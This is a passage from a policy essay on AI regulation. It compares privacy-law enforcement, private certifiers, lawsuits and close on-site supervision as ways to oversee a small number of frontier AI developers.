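Ball argues that private bodies could adapt faster than a central regulator. If lawsuits do little to deter the worst catastrophes, it could be worth giving up some lawsuits in exchange for real oversight. But the protection from lawsuits would also cover ordinary harms, for which lawsuits work reasonably well, and developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing on leniency. The FTC's experience with assessors whom companies chose and paid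 suggests these safeguards would have to be strong.

### Rights that individuals have only in privacy law

Under the GDPR, people whose data is misused can act without waiting for a regulator. They can ask a company for a copy of their data, have it erased in many cases, complain to an authority and sue for compensation. The awards are often small, though claims by many people can add up. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for a Facebook user who had lost control of data such as a phone number.

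Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets individuals sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. By contrast, only the Attorney General can enforce the state's AI safety law. The frontier AI laws in California and New York also do not let members of the public sue over violations, although whistleblowers have some rights of their own.

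The rights of access and erasure would not transfer well to AI safety. They depend on a link between a person and a record, and someone whom a future cyberattack might harm has no record to request. No one can erase a model from thousands of strangers' computers, either. The nearest substitute for access is the public version of a developer's framework and reports, but readers cannot use it to ask questions.

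Compensation would transfer better to AI safety, and general law already provides some of it. Victims in the United States can sue for negligence. An EU directive makes software manufacturers liable for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by defects, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Such liability should help victims of ordinary accidents, but victims of a catastrophe would compete for whatever money the company had left.

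Private suits could also make up for a slow or unwilling regulator. An attorney general may decline to sue a major local employer, and the public would seldom learn why. The law could let people seek a court order requiring a developer to publish or follow its framework, but not damages. This would give outsiders some power to enforce the law while limiting the incentive for opportunistic suits.

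### Supervising a handful of companies

Because the AI laws cover so few companies, a regulator can supervise each one closely. The British data protection authority has about one employee for every thousand organisations on its register. An AI regulator with 50 specialists supervising ten developers would have five for each developer. Ball argues that governments can therefore oversee frontier developers without a huge increase in staff.

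The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant. An AI regulator could similarly place staff inside each developer and give them the power to make the company resume a test it had quietly dropped. This would do more for safety than a fine two years later and would partly make up for the low penalties.

Ball would also regulate the company instead of individual models, because models now change almost weekly. A supervisor could then look at a developer's research practices, its security and all of its models, including unreleased ones.

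AI safety regulators need not be as short of money as data protection authorities have been. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois, like New York, can charge large developers for the cost of administering its law. Recruiting experts is harder, because the companies they would supervise can pay them far more. Wolff and colleagues expected technical complexity to be one of the main obstacles to enforcing the AI Act, and close supervision makes expertise even more important.

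With so few companies to supervise, a government can also easily single out one it dislikes. Curi reported that Anthropic, which has fought the Pentagon in court, told investors it would probably remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. The warning is self-interested, but it is a good reason to require regulators to explain their decisions publicly and to let companies challenge those decisions quickly before a judge.
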